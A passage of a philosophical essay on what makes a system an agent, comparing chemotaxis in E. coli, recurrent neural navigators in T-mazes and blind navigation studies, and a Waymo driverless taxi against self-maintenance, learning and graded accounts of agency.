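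Strictly, the thermostat fails the conditions of both individuality and normativity. Even if we treat everything inside the casing as an individual, its norm still comes from the householder. Normativity is therefore the condition that most clearly separates the thermostat from the bacterium, and it bears most directly on whose goal the system is pursuing.

### What self-maintenance adds

Barandiaran and colleagues derive the norms from self-maintenance. They describe an organism as a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down without the network. The network can continue only in some surroundings. They infer that conditions can be good or bad for the system itself, whatever any observer or designer wants, and that it ought to act in certain ways to keep going. They take much of this from Jonas, who traced purpose to metabolism.

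More recent writers have developed the idea under the name organisational closure. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, use the term to mean that an organism produces and maintains the constraints, such as enzymes and membranes, that make its processes possible. They argue that although a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour, the norms governing that behaviour have different origins. They also distinguish having goals from being an agent, which in their view requires a system to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures.

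*E. coli* may meet even this requirement in a modest way. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, point out that the bacterium turns down genes for respiration when the temperature rises, before the oxygen runs out. Bacteria can evolve a weaker link between the two if warmth stops being a reliable sign of low oxygen. The cell anticipates in the sense that it prepares for a condition that has not yet arrived, but it doesn't follow that any individual cell considers alternatives.

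Like Nahas, Fulda in *Naturalizing Biological Agency* calls machines' goals extrinsic and organisms' goals intrinsic, and counts only organisms as agents. But he thinks the self-maintenance account explains how physical processes can constitute an agent without showing why biologists need the concept of agency. He thinks they need it to explain patterns of behaviour. A cheetah chasing a gazelle would have turned left if the gazelle had jumped left, and an amoeba hunting a smaller organism shows much the same pattern with entirely different machinery. The goal explains what the two chases have in common.

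That is a good reason to talk about goals, but a torpedo following a ship shows the same pattern. If the cheetah is an agent and the torpedo isn't, the pattern can't be the reason. Fulda needs the claim about intrinsic goals to distinguish them, so the argument depends more on the self-maintenance account.

### Attractants that aren't food

The bacterium fits this account less well than it first appears to. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals that it cannot metabolise and ignores others that it metabolises extensively. The bacterium apparently responded to how a chemical affected its receptors, not to what the chemical did for the cell. On this picture, metabolism builds the steering mechanism but does not affect how it works from moment to moment.

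Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium as an agent only when its chemotaxis depends on its metabolism. They add in a note that a subsystem acts as an external constraint on the system if it regulates by a fixed norm, independently of the state of the whole. Adler's picture of the chemotaxis pathway fits that description closely, which makes it awkward to call the bacterium an agent by their standard. A cell that swims toward a useless chemical would be following a fixed rule much as a thermostat does, although evolution rather than a householder supplied the rule.

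Later evidence helps their case. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, review findings that metabolism influences some of *E. coli*'s movement, including its movement toward oxygen. Other researchers saw the bacterium swim toward glycerol, which Adler had listed among the foods that fail to attract it. In another species, *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the metabolism of one attractant stops movement toward that attractant but not toward others. Egbert and colleagues also simulated cells with no specialised sensors, in which a product of metabolism directly set the probability of tumbling. These cells still gathered where resources were plentiful. Horibe and Suzuki add that real bacteria swim away from normally attractive substances when the concentration becomes harmful.

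These findings show that the cell's condition can affect where it swims, but not that it always does. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether reflex-like behaviour counts as agency if it helps an organism survive but works independently of the rest of it. If it doesn't count, the same cell may be an agent when it moves toward oxygen but not when it moves toward a chemical that resembles food but is useless to it. If it does count because it usually helps the cell survive, the cell's present metabolism matters less than they suggest, and the mechanism's past success matters more.

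Self-maintenance lets us say what is wrong with swimming toward the lookalike. The cell climbs the gradient successfully but gets nothing it can use. This failure doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, whereas the torpedo that hit a noisemaker failed only in relation to the navy's purposes. The cell, however, cannot register its result as a failure.

### Agency without perception, and goals without observers

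The philosopher Tyler Burge offered a less demanding account of agency in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009). He argued that agency is older than perception, and that a simple organism can act without representing anything. On his account, the behaviour must be a coordinated activity of the whole organism and not just a process in one of its parts. Fulda cites Burge to support his own assumption that biological agency does not require mental capacities.

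The bacterium fits this view. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, the cell detects only a succession of changing intensities and has no information about its own movement through space. So it senses a chemical without perceiving a gradient or having beliefs about where food is. If Burge is right, these limits count against intentional agency but not against agency itself. A defender of the argument from the loop can welcome the conclusion that agency doesn't require perception or belief, but Burge's agents are organisms, so his account does not extend agency to a machine that senses equally little.

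All of these accounts assume that the bacterium really has a goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, asks whether statements about such goals are literally true, reflect a human tendency to see purposes everywhere, or are useful without being true. The biologist Ernst Mayr said that the goal of a bacterium's movement is to reach an area of higher oxygen, and held that a genetic program encodes such goals. The philosopher Ernest Nagel preferred to identify goals by behaviour that reaches the same end by different routes and despite disturbances. Okasha notes that both assumed that goal-directedness is an objective property and that they already knew which processes had it. He doubts that these assumptions are justified, partly because "goal-directed" is not a technical term in biology.

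Okasha also gives an example of how easily a goal can differ from the benefit of pursuing it. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day in response to light. Experiments with artificial lights suggest that their goal is to keep the light constant, but the benefit is probably something that goes along with light, such as avoiding predators. The bacterium's goal is also hard to identify. We could describe it as more attractant, more food or continued life, because in normal surroundings the same swimming serves all three.

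The question seems to have two parts. Cells climb concentration gradients, recover from disturbances and stop comparing concentrations when they lack certain enzymes, whether or not anyone is watching. But which of several coinciding outcomes we call "the goal" may depend partly on our interests. The self-maintenance account narrows the choice by favouring outcomes that keep the cell going. However, this identifies what is good for the bacterium, and an organism may pursue something that isn't good for it.

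### Goals that harm their owners

People often pursue goals that harm their own survival. A hunger striker refuses food for a political cause, and a smoker keeps smoking despite the damage. The striker's goal is surely her own, yet pursuing it weakens the processes that keep her alive. If goals belong to a system because they serve its survival, the striker's goal should not count as her own.

Barandiaran and colleagues reply that habits, coherent patterns of behaviour and psychological stability can maintain themselves, like living bodies, and that each can set its own norms. Every cigarette strengthens the habit that leads to the next one, so smoking can satisfy the habit's norm while harming the lungs. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

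The reply explains how a goal can persist against the body's interests, but it explains less well what makes a goal someone's own. Many smokers want to stop, and would say that the habit keeps going in spite of them. The hunger striker, though, has no habit of starving. We might say that she is maintaining her identity as someone who stands by her commitments, but that assumes the commitment is already part of who she is, so self-maintenance can't be what makes it hers.

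Another possible reply draws on *Embodied cognition and circular causality* (2015), which distinguishes constitutive autonomy, the internal activity that keeps an organism in existence, from behavioural autonomy, which includes how far the organism sets its own goals and copes with an uncertain environment. The striker's goal could be her own because of her behavioural autonomy, even though it threatens her constitutive autonomy. The paper treats constitutive autonomy as more fundamental, since a dead organism sets no goals. She must therefore be alive to have goals, but it doesn't follow that survival is what makes each goal hers. This reply also leaves room for a machine that sets its own goals without maintaining itself, unless there is some further reason why only living things could set their own goals.

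To see what self-maintenance contributes, suppose a laboratory device replaced each part of an *E. coli* cell as it wore out, so that the cell would last whether or not it found food. Its receptors and motors would work as before, and it would still swim up the gradient. Failure would no longer be bad for the cell, so we would have less reason to care whether it succeeded. But it is much less obvious that the cell would have stopped pursuing anything, or that its goal would now belong to the device. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that without the risk of breakdown, the cell no longer succeeds or fails, and we merely choose to describe its movement that way. That reply assumes that a system's standard of success can come only from what is good or bad for it, which the hunger striker gives us reason to doubt.

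On the self-maintenance account, too, the origin of a goal doesn't settle whether a system is an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues deny that agents must be alive, and allow that a norm may come partly from outside, as social norms do, if the individual adopts it and success or failure has some effect on that individual. López-Díaz and Gershenson note that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch. If engineers built one that fed and repaired itself as *E. coli* does, it would meet all three conditions despite having makers. The thermostat fails because its continued existence doesn't depend on the goal it serves, and it would fail for the same reason if it had evolved. A robot that has to find its charger falls in between, since its activity keeps its battery charged but doesn't rebuild its parts.

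## The simulated navigator with a recurrent memory

The bacterium's memory lasts about four seconds, while a neural network that learns to steer through a simulated building can keep information for hundreds of steps. Computer scientists routinely call such a network an agent, but calling it a navigator leaves open whether it is an agent. Researchers can remove its memory without changing the rest of the set-up, so it is a good case for asking what recurrence adds to a perception-action loop with a navigation goal.

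Many of these networks update their memory by a rule of this form:

*h*(*t*) = *f*(*h*(*t* − 1), *x*(*t*), *a*(*t* − 1))

At step *t*, the network's memory is a list of numbers called the hidden state, *h*(*t*). The function *f* computes it from the previous hidden state *h*(*t* − 1), the current sensory input *x*(*t*), and the network's last action *a*(*t* − 1). Training shapes *f*, which then usually stays fixed while the hidden state changes at every step. Another function chooses the next action.

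The rule is recurrent because *h* appears on both sides. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* that the practical advantage is a hidden state that stays the same size while the history of inputs and actions keeps growing. Including the last action lets the network compare what it did with what followed. If it tried to move forward and its position did not change, it probably hit a wall.

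### The T-maze

The T-maze is a classic test of this kind of memory. A navigator starts at one end of a corridor, where a cue points left or right. The junction at the other end looks the same either way, and the reward is on the side the cue pointed to.

Suppose the cue points left half the time, and a policy that sees only the junction turns left with probability *p*. It succeeds with probability ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*), which is ½ for any *p*. Training cannot improve on this, because the junction contains no information about the cue.

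The navigator can solve the problem by remembering a single number. Let *x* be −1 for a left cue, +1 for a right cue and 0 everywhere else, and let *f* add the input to the old hidden state. After a right cue, *h* is 1 all the way down the corridor. A navigator that turns right when *h* is positive and left when it is negative will succeed however long the corridor is.

Adding the cues stops working if the maze continues. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an endless T-maze, a chain of corridors that each begin with a new cue. If the first three cues are right, right and left, the sum at the third junction is +1, and the navigator turns right when it should turn left. The navigator needs an *f* that keeps the old number when there is no cue and replaces it when a new cue appears.

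How much a navigator must remember also depends on what it will see later. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that sees which side of an object to grasp and which of two slots to put it in, and then has to wait. While it waits, neither fact affects its actions, but it must remember both, which takes two bits. After the grasp it needs one bit, and after placing the object it needs none. If the correct slot were going to light up again just before the robot had to use it, the robot would not need to remember which one it was.

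*More Than Irrational* (2025) simulated navigators with unreliable memories in a version of the T-maze where they first had to go and look at an object. A navigator with a 40% chance of losing the memory learned to look for longer, and one with a 70% chance learned to go back and check. A navigator with no memory guessed without looking, which makes sense, since it could not have used anything it saw.

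### Memory outside the network

A policy without recurrence can sometimes pass a memory test by using its position to store the cue. In a wide corridor, it could move to the left wall after a left cue and to the right wall after a right cue, then turn toward the wall beside it at the junction. *On Memory Mechanism in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes such a policy, which moves to one position on receiving message A and another on receiving message B, then uses its position as a record of the message. Li and colleagues also warn that a robot can store a cue in its pose.

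Designers of memory tests try to prevent this. *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) describes a T-maze that stops the player from acting on the cue for a set number of steps, then moves the player to the centre of the maze. But a policy with no memory found another way around a task in *Explain My Surprise* (2022). The player was supposed to remember the colour of a column and collect objects of that colour. The policy learned to keep the column in sight instead.

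Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, measured how much memory the surroundings can replace. They trained simple navigators to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid, with or without a visible line along the shortest route. A navigator that could see the line and had 16 adjustable weights per action collected more reward than one that had 64 but could not see the line. Nobody had trained it specifically to use the line as a memory aid.

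A navigator can pursue its goal more robustly by storing the cue in its network's hidden state than by storing it in its position. If a gust of wind blows both kinds of navigator from the left wall to the right, the one with a hidden state can still turn left. The other will turn right, because the wind has changed its memory as well as its location.

### Finding the way blind

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, tested how well a navigator could find its way with almost nothing except memory. They put a simulated cylinder in virtual copies of real buildings and gave it a destination, such as a point 5 metres north and 2 metres west of its start. The cylinder had no sight, hearing or touch. At each step, its recurrent network received the coordinates of the goal, its position and heading relative to the start, a signal showing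 whether it was close to the goal, and its previous action. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop.

Wijmans and colleagues trained a network by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the network so that actions followed by reward become more likely. The network received reward for getting closer to the goal and for stopping there, and a small penalty at every step. Training lasted about 2 billion steps across 483 virtual scenes. Nothing in the network's design or the reward was specific to mapping.

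In buildings it had never entered, the navigator reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Its routes scored 62.9% on a measure that combines success with closeness to the shortest route. Wijmans and colleagues also tested a simple rule of heading straight for the goal and following the wall when blocked. Even with perfect advice about which way to turn at each wall, this rule scored 46% on the same measure.

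When Wijmans and colleagues cut the navigator's memory to the current step, it almost never succeeded, although it still received its own position and the goal's. It could have worked out the direction of the goal from these, as the torpedo does from a noise, but it had no record of the walls in between. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, during which the navigator travelled 89 metres on average. This test may exaggerate the loss, because the network had learned with a longer memory. But even a navigator trained with a 256-step memory, the longest limit they used in training, did worse than one with unlimited memory.

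After a navigator had reached its goal, they then copied its final hidden state into a second navigator at the original starting point. The second navigator scored 85.0% for its routes because it skipped the first one's detours and took shortcuts. The copied memory was just as useful for the return journey.

Finally, they trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the hidden state. The overlap between the drawn and true plans averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the hidden state came from an untrained network moved along the same route. Part of the plan came from the drawing network, which had learned how buildings are usually laid out. It may also extract information that the navigator never uses. The transplant is better evidence of a usable map, because the second navigator steered by the memory. However, that navigator had learned to read such memories during its own training.

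A recurrent network can learn a map, but whether it does depends on what the task demands. Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence of a map in navigators with a depth camera. These navigators may have had easier ways to solve the task. When they trained a blind navigator in a single building with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest routes there and failed in every other building.

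In an earlier study, *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network directly to track its position from its own movements. Some of its units became active in patterns resembling those of grid cells, neurons in mammals that fire when the animal is at regularly spaced locations. A navigator used these units to find its way. The blind navigators were not trained directly to track their position, but their sensor already supplied it.

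More recent work has tested whether the navigator depends on the information researchers can decode from its hidden state. Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained a recurrent navigator that saw only a 3-by-3 patch of a 10-by-10 maze. It reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new mazes. After each success they returned it to the start without resetting its hidden state, and its routes became shorter over repeated attempts. When they disturbed the parts of the hidden state that best matched its routes, the average path doubled in length and the success rate halved. This shows that the navigator needs those parts. It doesn't show that they form a map, because damage to a learned habit could also make its routes longer.

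In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a simulated drone had to avoid other aircraft. Only the recurrent version progressed to the hardest setting, with ten aircraft to avoid, and its hidden state retained information no longer in its current input. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that adding a spatial memory to recurrent units improves long-range navigation without a map.

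### What recurrence adds to agency

Recurrence lets a system pursue a goal when its present input does not contain enough guidance. Minimal agency does not require it, because the torpedo pursues a ship with almost no memory. Recurrence is also not enough to make a system an agent, since a recurrent network that only forecasts tomorrow's temperature need not act on anything.

This helps with the problem of missing goals that Scheffler raised against the feedback account. Suppose we give the blind navigator the coordinates of a point inside a sealed room. It would probably still set out toward the point, although it receives no signal from there and can never arrive. However, the coordinates, which are part of its input at every step, direct it to that particular place, while recurrence helps it deal with the walls.

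In the T-maze, by contrast, the hidden state carries the goal itself. Two identical navigators can receive the same input at the same junction and turn in opposite directions because they saw different cues earlier. To explain the difference, we have to mention an internal state that carries information about a cue no longer present. This state is closer to the desires and beliefs in Davidson's theory than anything in the torpedo is. If we flipped the sign of *h* halfway down the corridor, we would be tempted to say that the navigator had misremembered. But the hidden state may be about the cue only for the people who built the maze.

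A policy can also turn differently after different cues by recording the cue in its position, so an account that ties this ability to recurrence is too narrow. Tao and colleagues note that transformers, the networks behind most language models, use a fixed window of earlier inputs instead of recurrence. The T-maze requires information about the past that can guide present action, and a hidden state is one place to keep that information.

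### Does an agent have to learn?

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024) that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. Such a system interacts with its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response to feedback on how well it is doing. Its behaviour therefore depends on what similar behaviour brought about in the past. A torpedo uses feedback to correct its heading, but it does not learn to steer better from its misses. Butlin also holds that learners that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead can, in a reasonable sense, act for reasons.

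*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) similarly treats reinforcement learning as a useful starting point for examining agency in AI, partly because reinforcement learning is central to agency in humans and other animals. It associates intentional agency with planning, memory and learning, but leaves open whether these capacities are necessary or sufficient for it. On this view, a recurrent memory makes it more likely that a navigator has intentional agency, but does not prove it.

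Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, makes a stronger claim. He argues that agency requires control, that an agent has control only if the mechanism behind its action is its own, and that a mechanism becomes the agent's own through learning. His main example is a simple program that plays a game against an attacker, who shows an arrow before each move. The program has to block the move. At first it has no information about how the arrows relate to the moves, but successful blocks gradually change the probabilities of its responses. In Räz's view, the designers give up control through this process and the program acquires it. His notion of agency is intentionally thin and requires no reasons or intentions.

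Recurrence does not automatically count as learning in this sense. Räz holds that learning requires present behaviour to depend on past experience, but he denies that this is enough for control. The bacterium's methylation level depends on its recent past, but swimming does not make the cell better at finding food. By contrast, the navigators that Jin and Jia trained improve their routes through a maze as the hidden state carries information from one attempt to the next.

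If Räz is right, the bacterium is probably not an agent, and neither is a newborn baby. He accepts the second result and tells his readers that they were not agents at birth. But if we copied a trained navigator's finished weights into a new machine, the copy would behave exactly like the original from its first step without having learned anything itself. If only the original has control, then two systems with the same abilities differ in agency because of events that no longer affect what either can do. Räz could reply that the copied mechanism still has a history of learning. But then a system can get control from another system's learning, and it is harder to explain why a bacterium could not get it from evolution.

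Learning also gives a system some of its own methods, but it is less clear that it gives the system its own goal. The blind navigators spent most of their time following walls, which was a good way to cope without sight. Nobody had programmed this, and the reward favoured straighter routes. But Wijmans and colleagues chose the destination and decided to reward the navigators for getting closer to it. During testing the navigators received no reward and still headed for the destination, so the goal no longer depended on continuing reward, although it had come from outside them. Whether that makes the goal their own is as much a question for them as for children who keep following their parents' rules after leaving home.

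### Unfolding the loop

Suppose a recurrent network runs for three steps. If we leave out the actions, its final state is *f*(*f*(*f*(*h*(0), *x*(1)), *x*(2)), *x*(3)). We could connect three copies of *f* in a row, each passing its result to the next. This feedforward network would give the same output, but no part of it would send activity back to itself. We can do the same for any recurrent network that runs for a known, finite number of steps.

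*Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) observes that unfolding a realistic recurrent network can produce a feedforward network too deep to be practical. The blind navigator has three recurrent layers and takes up to 2,000 steps per trip, so its feedforward equivalent would need about 6,000 layers and still couldn't handle a longer trip.

Doerig and colleagues (2019) used this equivalence in *The unfolding argument* to criticise causal structure theories, on which consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another. One of these is integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with integrated information, roughly the causal power that a system has as a whole beyond that of its parts. Another is recurrent processing theory, which holds that consciousness requires feedback in sensory processing. They argue that experiments on consciousness rely on what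 subjects report or do, and an unfolded network would produce the same reports and behaviour as the recurrent one, so no such experiment could show that one is conscious and the other isn't. They conclude that these theories are either false or outside science.

Integrated information theorists accept that behaviour can't distinguish the two networks, but they don't think it has to. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* holds that typical computer architectures are unsuitable for consciousness, however closely their behaviour resembles ours. The theory derives a physical measure from the character of experience, and its supporters hope to validate it on human brains before applying it elsewhere. On this view, even the recurrent navigator would not be conscious if it ran on an ordinary computer, because consciousness depends on the causal structure of the hardware.

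He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, have since made the equivalence exact for small networks. They compared a recurrent network of four noisy units with a feedforward chain that had identical input and output at a chosen delay. The recurrent network had 0.28 bits of integrated information and the chain had none. No number of trials that recorded only input and output at that delay could distinguish them, but recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. An experimenter who can look inside can therefore find out which structure is present, but this does not answer Doerig and colleagues' objection that we have no independent way to check whether the structure matters for consciousness.

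The argument has less force against theories of agency. Most accounts of minimal agency concern what a system does in its surroundings, and the unfolded navigator would still sense, move and sense the results, even without its internal loop. If the original was a minimal agent, it's hard to see why the unfolded version would not be one for the 2,000 steps it lasts. But *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* holds that directedness toward goals comes from a loop inside the system. Anyone who agrees would face a version of the same challenge, since no one could tell from the navigator's behaviour over those steps that its agency had disappeared.

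### Recurrence, agency and embodiment as separate indicators

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, drew up a list of 14 properties that scientific theories associate with consciousness. They treated the properties as indicators that make consciousness more or less likely, not as a test that a system passes or fails. The list separates three properties that people often run together when they discuss robots:

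- **Recurrence.** The parts of the system that process its input use recurrent computation. This comes from recurrent processing theory.
- **Agency.** The system learns from feedback and selects its outputs so as to pursue goals, especially when it responds flexibly to competing goals.
- **Embodiment.** The system models how its outputs affect its inputs, and uses this model in perception or control.

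The torpedo has none of these, despite its loop and its goal. A recurrent speech recogniser may have only the first. The blind navigator learned from feedback to pursue a goal, and it also has some claim to embodiment, though its body is a simulated cylinder. Wijmans and colleagues could tell with 98% accuracy from its hidden state whether its last move had ended in a collision, although it had no collision sensor. It had apparently learned how its position should change when it moved forward. But the navigator has only one goal at a time, so it shows little of the flexibility that would strengthen its claim to agency.

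*Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems*, a 2025 update of the approach, stresses that builders can produce the outward signs of an indicator with minimal mechanisms, so assessments should also examine how a system works inside. Neither version implies that minimal agency requires consciousness.

### A sensory loop inside a navigator

*ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (Sanyal, 2026) is a small example of such an examination. It is based on the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's proposal that sensation arises when a response to a stimulus feeds back on itself and so outlasts the stimulus. Sanyal built three versions of a simulated navigator by hand, none of which could learn. The baseline had no recurrent loop. The second version had one that fed each sensory signal back into the next and kept a running average, so a signal persisted after its cause had gone. The third added an "affect" system,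 a set of numbers for how well a simulated bodily budget was doing, which influenced the choice of action.

| Measure | Baseline | Loop | Loop and affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hazard contacts on a grid | 14.3 | 2.45 | 0.26 |
| Goals reached on the grid | 50% | 72% | 99% |
| Steps of planned caution after a hazard | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| Fall in sensory persistence after the lesion | 0% | 20.3% | 27.9% |

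In the caution test, Sanyal exposed each navigator to a hazard for one step, removed the hazard, and recorded which actions it planned over the next 200 steps. In the lesion test, he switched off the feedback and the running average during a run. This shortened the time that sensory signals persisted in the two versions with a loop and made no difference to the baseline.

Sanyal concedes that the lesion result is partly circular, because he had built the persistence out of the mechanism he then switched off. The result mainly confirms that the program works as intended. The caution test is more informative. The trace of the hazard persisted in the version with only a loop, but it prolonged caution only in the version where the affect system influenced the choice of action. The loop may still have contributed something on its own, since the version without affect touched far fewer hazards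 on the grid than the baseline did.

Sanyal also tested whether the navigators preferred a scenic route to an equally safe dull one. The version with affect kept its preference even when the scenic route was more familiar, whereas the other two seemed slightly more influenced by novelty. The interval around that difference included zero, so the contrast is weak. The affect version's preference was also built in, since scenic surroundings directly raised the score its affect system gave to an action.

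He does not claim that any version is conscious, or that these tests detect sentience. His worlds were tiny, and he calls the bodily budget a bookkeeping abstraction. The caution result is still relevant to agency, even if not to consciousness. A memory of a hazard, like the road-sign labels that never reached the car's steering, does nothing for a navigator's goal unless it affects what the navigator does next.

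## The driverless car

The simulated navigator had one destination, no traffic and no laws to obey. A driverless taxi has to reach its destination on real streets while avoiding people, obeying traffic laws and keeping its passenger comfortable. If a perception-action loop with a navigation goal is enough for agency, the car is an agent. But people choose its destination, its rules and its standards of good driving. Philosophers who have considered such machines disagree mainly about whether that matters.

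### One trip

Waymo carries passengers in cars with no human driver. It began as a Google project in 2009 (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the software, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds some details. Both are partly advertisements, but they explain how the software's parts work together.

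Suppose a passenger asks to go to the railway station. The car is travelling at 10 metres per second, with a cyclist ahead and a parked van beyond her.

The car senses the street with cameras, radar and lidar. Lidar uses laser light to measure distances and capture the shapes of things, cameras detect signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works in rain and fog. The car also carries a detailed map. Waymo treats the map as one more input and likens it to a memory, which frees the car's computer to deal with anything new, such as a temporary stop sign.

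A network called the sensor fusion encoder combines the sensor readings over time and picks out dozens of objects in the scene, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains. It is fast because something could appear from behind a parked car. Suppose one reading puts the cyclist 20 metres ahead, and another half a second later puts her 17 metres ahead. If the car has moved 5 metres in that time, she has moved 2 metres, so her speed is 4 metres per second. The car has to track its own motion to work this out, and *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) lists the vehicle's own history among the inputs.

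A slower network, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets the scene as a whole. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle on the road ahead. Even if the lanes are clear, this network can signal that the car should take another route or turn around. It is too slow to control the car directly, so it only supplies hints.

Both networks send their results to a third, the world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. The car is gaining on the cyclist at 6 metres per second and would reach her in just under three seconds. She will probably move out to pass the van, so the car plans to slow down. A separate system checks the plan against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it.

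When the car brakes, the cyclist sees that she has room and moves out, so the car's next readings show her in a new position partly because it braked. Waymo's engineers can't reproduce this by playing back recordings, because recorded traffic doesn't react to the car, so they use simulated traffic that does react. A car driving through a recording would still classify its input repeatedly, but it would lose much of the loop that premise 2 describes.

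### Three ways to control a car

The online essay that imagined a car on a precisely known path compares that car with two more capable designs. An adaptive car follows simple rules, such as moving a little to the left when another vehicle is too close on the right. It has the same kind of control as a thermostat or the torpedo. A planning car simulates the next few seconds under various plans and looks for one that works. It has one feedback loop inside another, because it improves its plan in simulation while its driving changes the real traffic.

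The fixed-path car would hit the cyclist when she moved out. The adaptive car would brake once she was too close, and the planning car would slow down before she moved. The planning car comes close to the more demanding notion of agency that Adlam and colleagues prefer.

According to the essay, real driverless cars are planning cars. Waymo's car doesn't fit this description exactly, because a trained network proposes trajectories and a separate system rejects bad ones. Much of the trial and error also happens before the trip. Waymo (2026) reports that its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds and encounters complex situations there long before it does on public roads. Some of the car's apparent foresight may therefore be a trained habit of slowing down for cyclists near parked vans. An onlooker couldn't tell this habit from a comparison of possible futures. An unfamiliar situation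 in which the habit gave the wrong answer would be a better test.

The essay also suggests that beliefs are a by-product of separating perception from planning. The car's beliefs would then be whatever its perception system passes to its planning system. In Waymo's car this includes an explicit list of objects, partly so that the checking system has something to check. A network that turned camera images directly into steering commands might have no such list, even if it drove identically. A realist about intentional agency would still ask whether the entry for the cyclist in Waymo's list is really about a cyclist, which is the difficulty that Searle's robot raises.

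### Which goals does the car form?

The passenger chose the station. Lawmakers wrote the traffic rules, and Waymo's engineers decided that the car should drive safely, legally and comfortably. During the trip, the car also forms goals that no person chooses at the time, such as waiting behind the cyclist, changing lane or taking another street, and in a limited sense these goals are its own.

The engineers still influence them, as a simple planner with invented numbers shows. Suppose the van is now blocking the car's lane. For each plan, the planner adds up the delay in seconds, a discomfort score, and a risk score multiplied by a weight. It chooses the plan with the lowest total.

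| Plan | Delay | Discomfort | Risk | Cost with a risk weight of 5 | Cost with a risk weight of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the van to move | 40 | 0 | 1 | 45 | 90 |
| Change lane at once | 2 | 3 | 6 | 35 | 305 |
| Let one car pass, then change lane | 6 | 1 | 2 | 17 | 107 |

With a weight of 5 on risk, the car lets the other car pass and then changes lane, but with a weight of 50 it waits behind the van. An engineer who raised the weight decided how much risk would count against delay. The engineer did not decide that this car should wait behind this van, and may never have thought about vans.

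In Waymo's car, training serves much of the purpose of these weights. The driving network receives rewards and penalties in simulation, and a separate evaluation system called the Critic checks for faults ranging from illegal manoeuvres to uncomfortable braking. The finished software may contain no single number that sets the importance of comfort.

The driving network may receive some instructions from another part of the car. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* presents a research model from Waymo in which a router supplies commands such as "turn left" and the network returns the points the car should pass through. The network is then given the goal of turning left, although the car as a whole formed that goal.

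### Agency by degrees

In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton list seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees, rather than looking for a single definition of agency. They call the resulting pattern the system's agential profile. Their list applies to the trip roughly as follows.

| Capacity | The car |
|---|---|
| Representation | Tracks the street, its own motion and the paths open to it |
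| Goal-directedness | Heads for the station, which the passenger chose |
| Expectation | Predicts what others will do and favours some paths over others |
| Decision-making | Selects a path and follows it |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Plans a sequence of movements and checks it |
| Learning | Revises its prediction when the cyclist moves, but not its way of driving |
| Autonomy | Drives without step-by-step instructions |

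Chai and Railton count driverless cars as embodied agents. They point out that a taxi would be little use if passengers had to specify every action, and that a car avoiding an accident has no time to consult anyone. They also see little reason to deny some agency to a sponge larva that swims toward light, or to a vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks it for dust. They note that people set most of the final goals of today's AI systems, whereas humans and other natural agents also form and modify their own. They think this limits what the machines can do but doesn't stop them from being agents.

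A profile of the car's capacities is more informative than a yes or no, since it shows that the car is good at planning a path and poor at learning during a trip. However, it doesn't settle whether any one capacity is necessary for agency. Someone who thinks an agent must have its own final goals won't accept that the car is an agent, even if it scores highly on everything else.

*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) also describes agency by degrees, using five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A chess program may plan further ahead than the car, but the car has far more direct impact. It is harder to judge whether the car acts for reasons. The cyclist's position causes it to slow down, but that doesn't settle the question, because a loud noise can cause a person to jump without being the person's reason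 for jumping.

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, asks what functions a driverless car can perform. Nyholm argues that the car has basic agency, though only in traffic, because it pursues goals based on representations of its surroundings. It also follows rules, which makes its agency "principled". People supervise it and can stop it or change its software. Nyholm denies that it has responsible agency, because it can't discuss or defend what it did.

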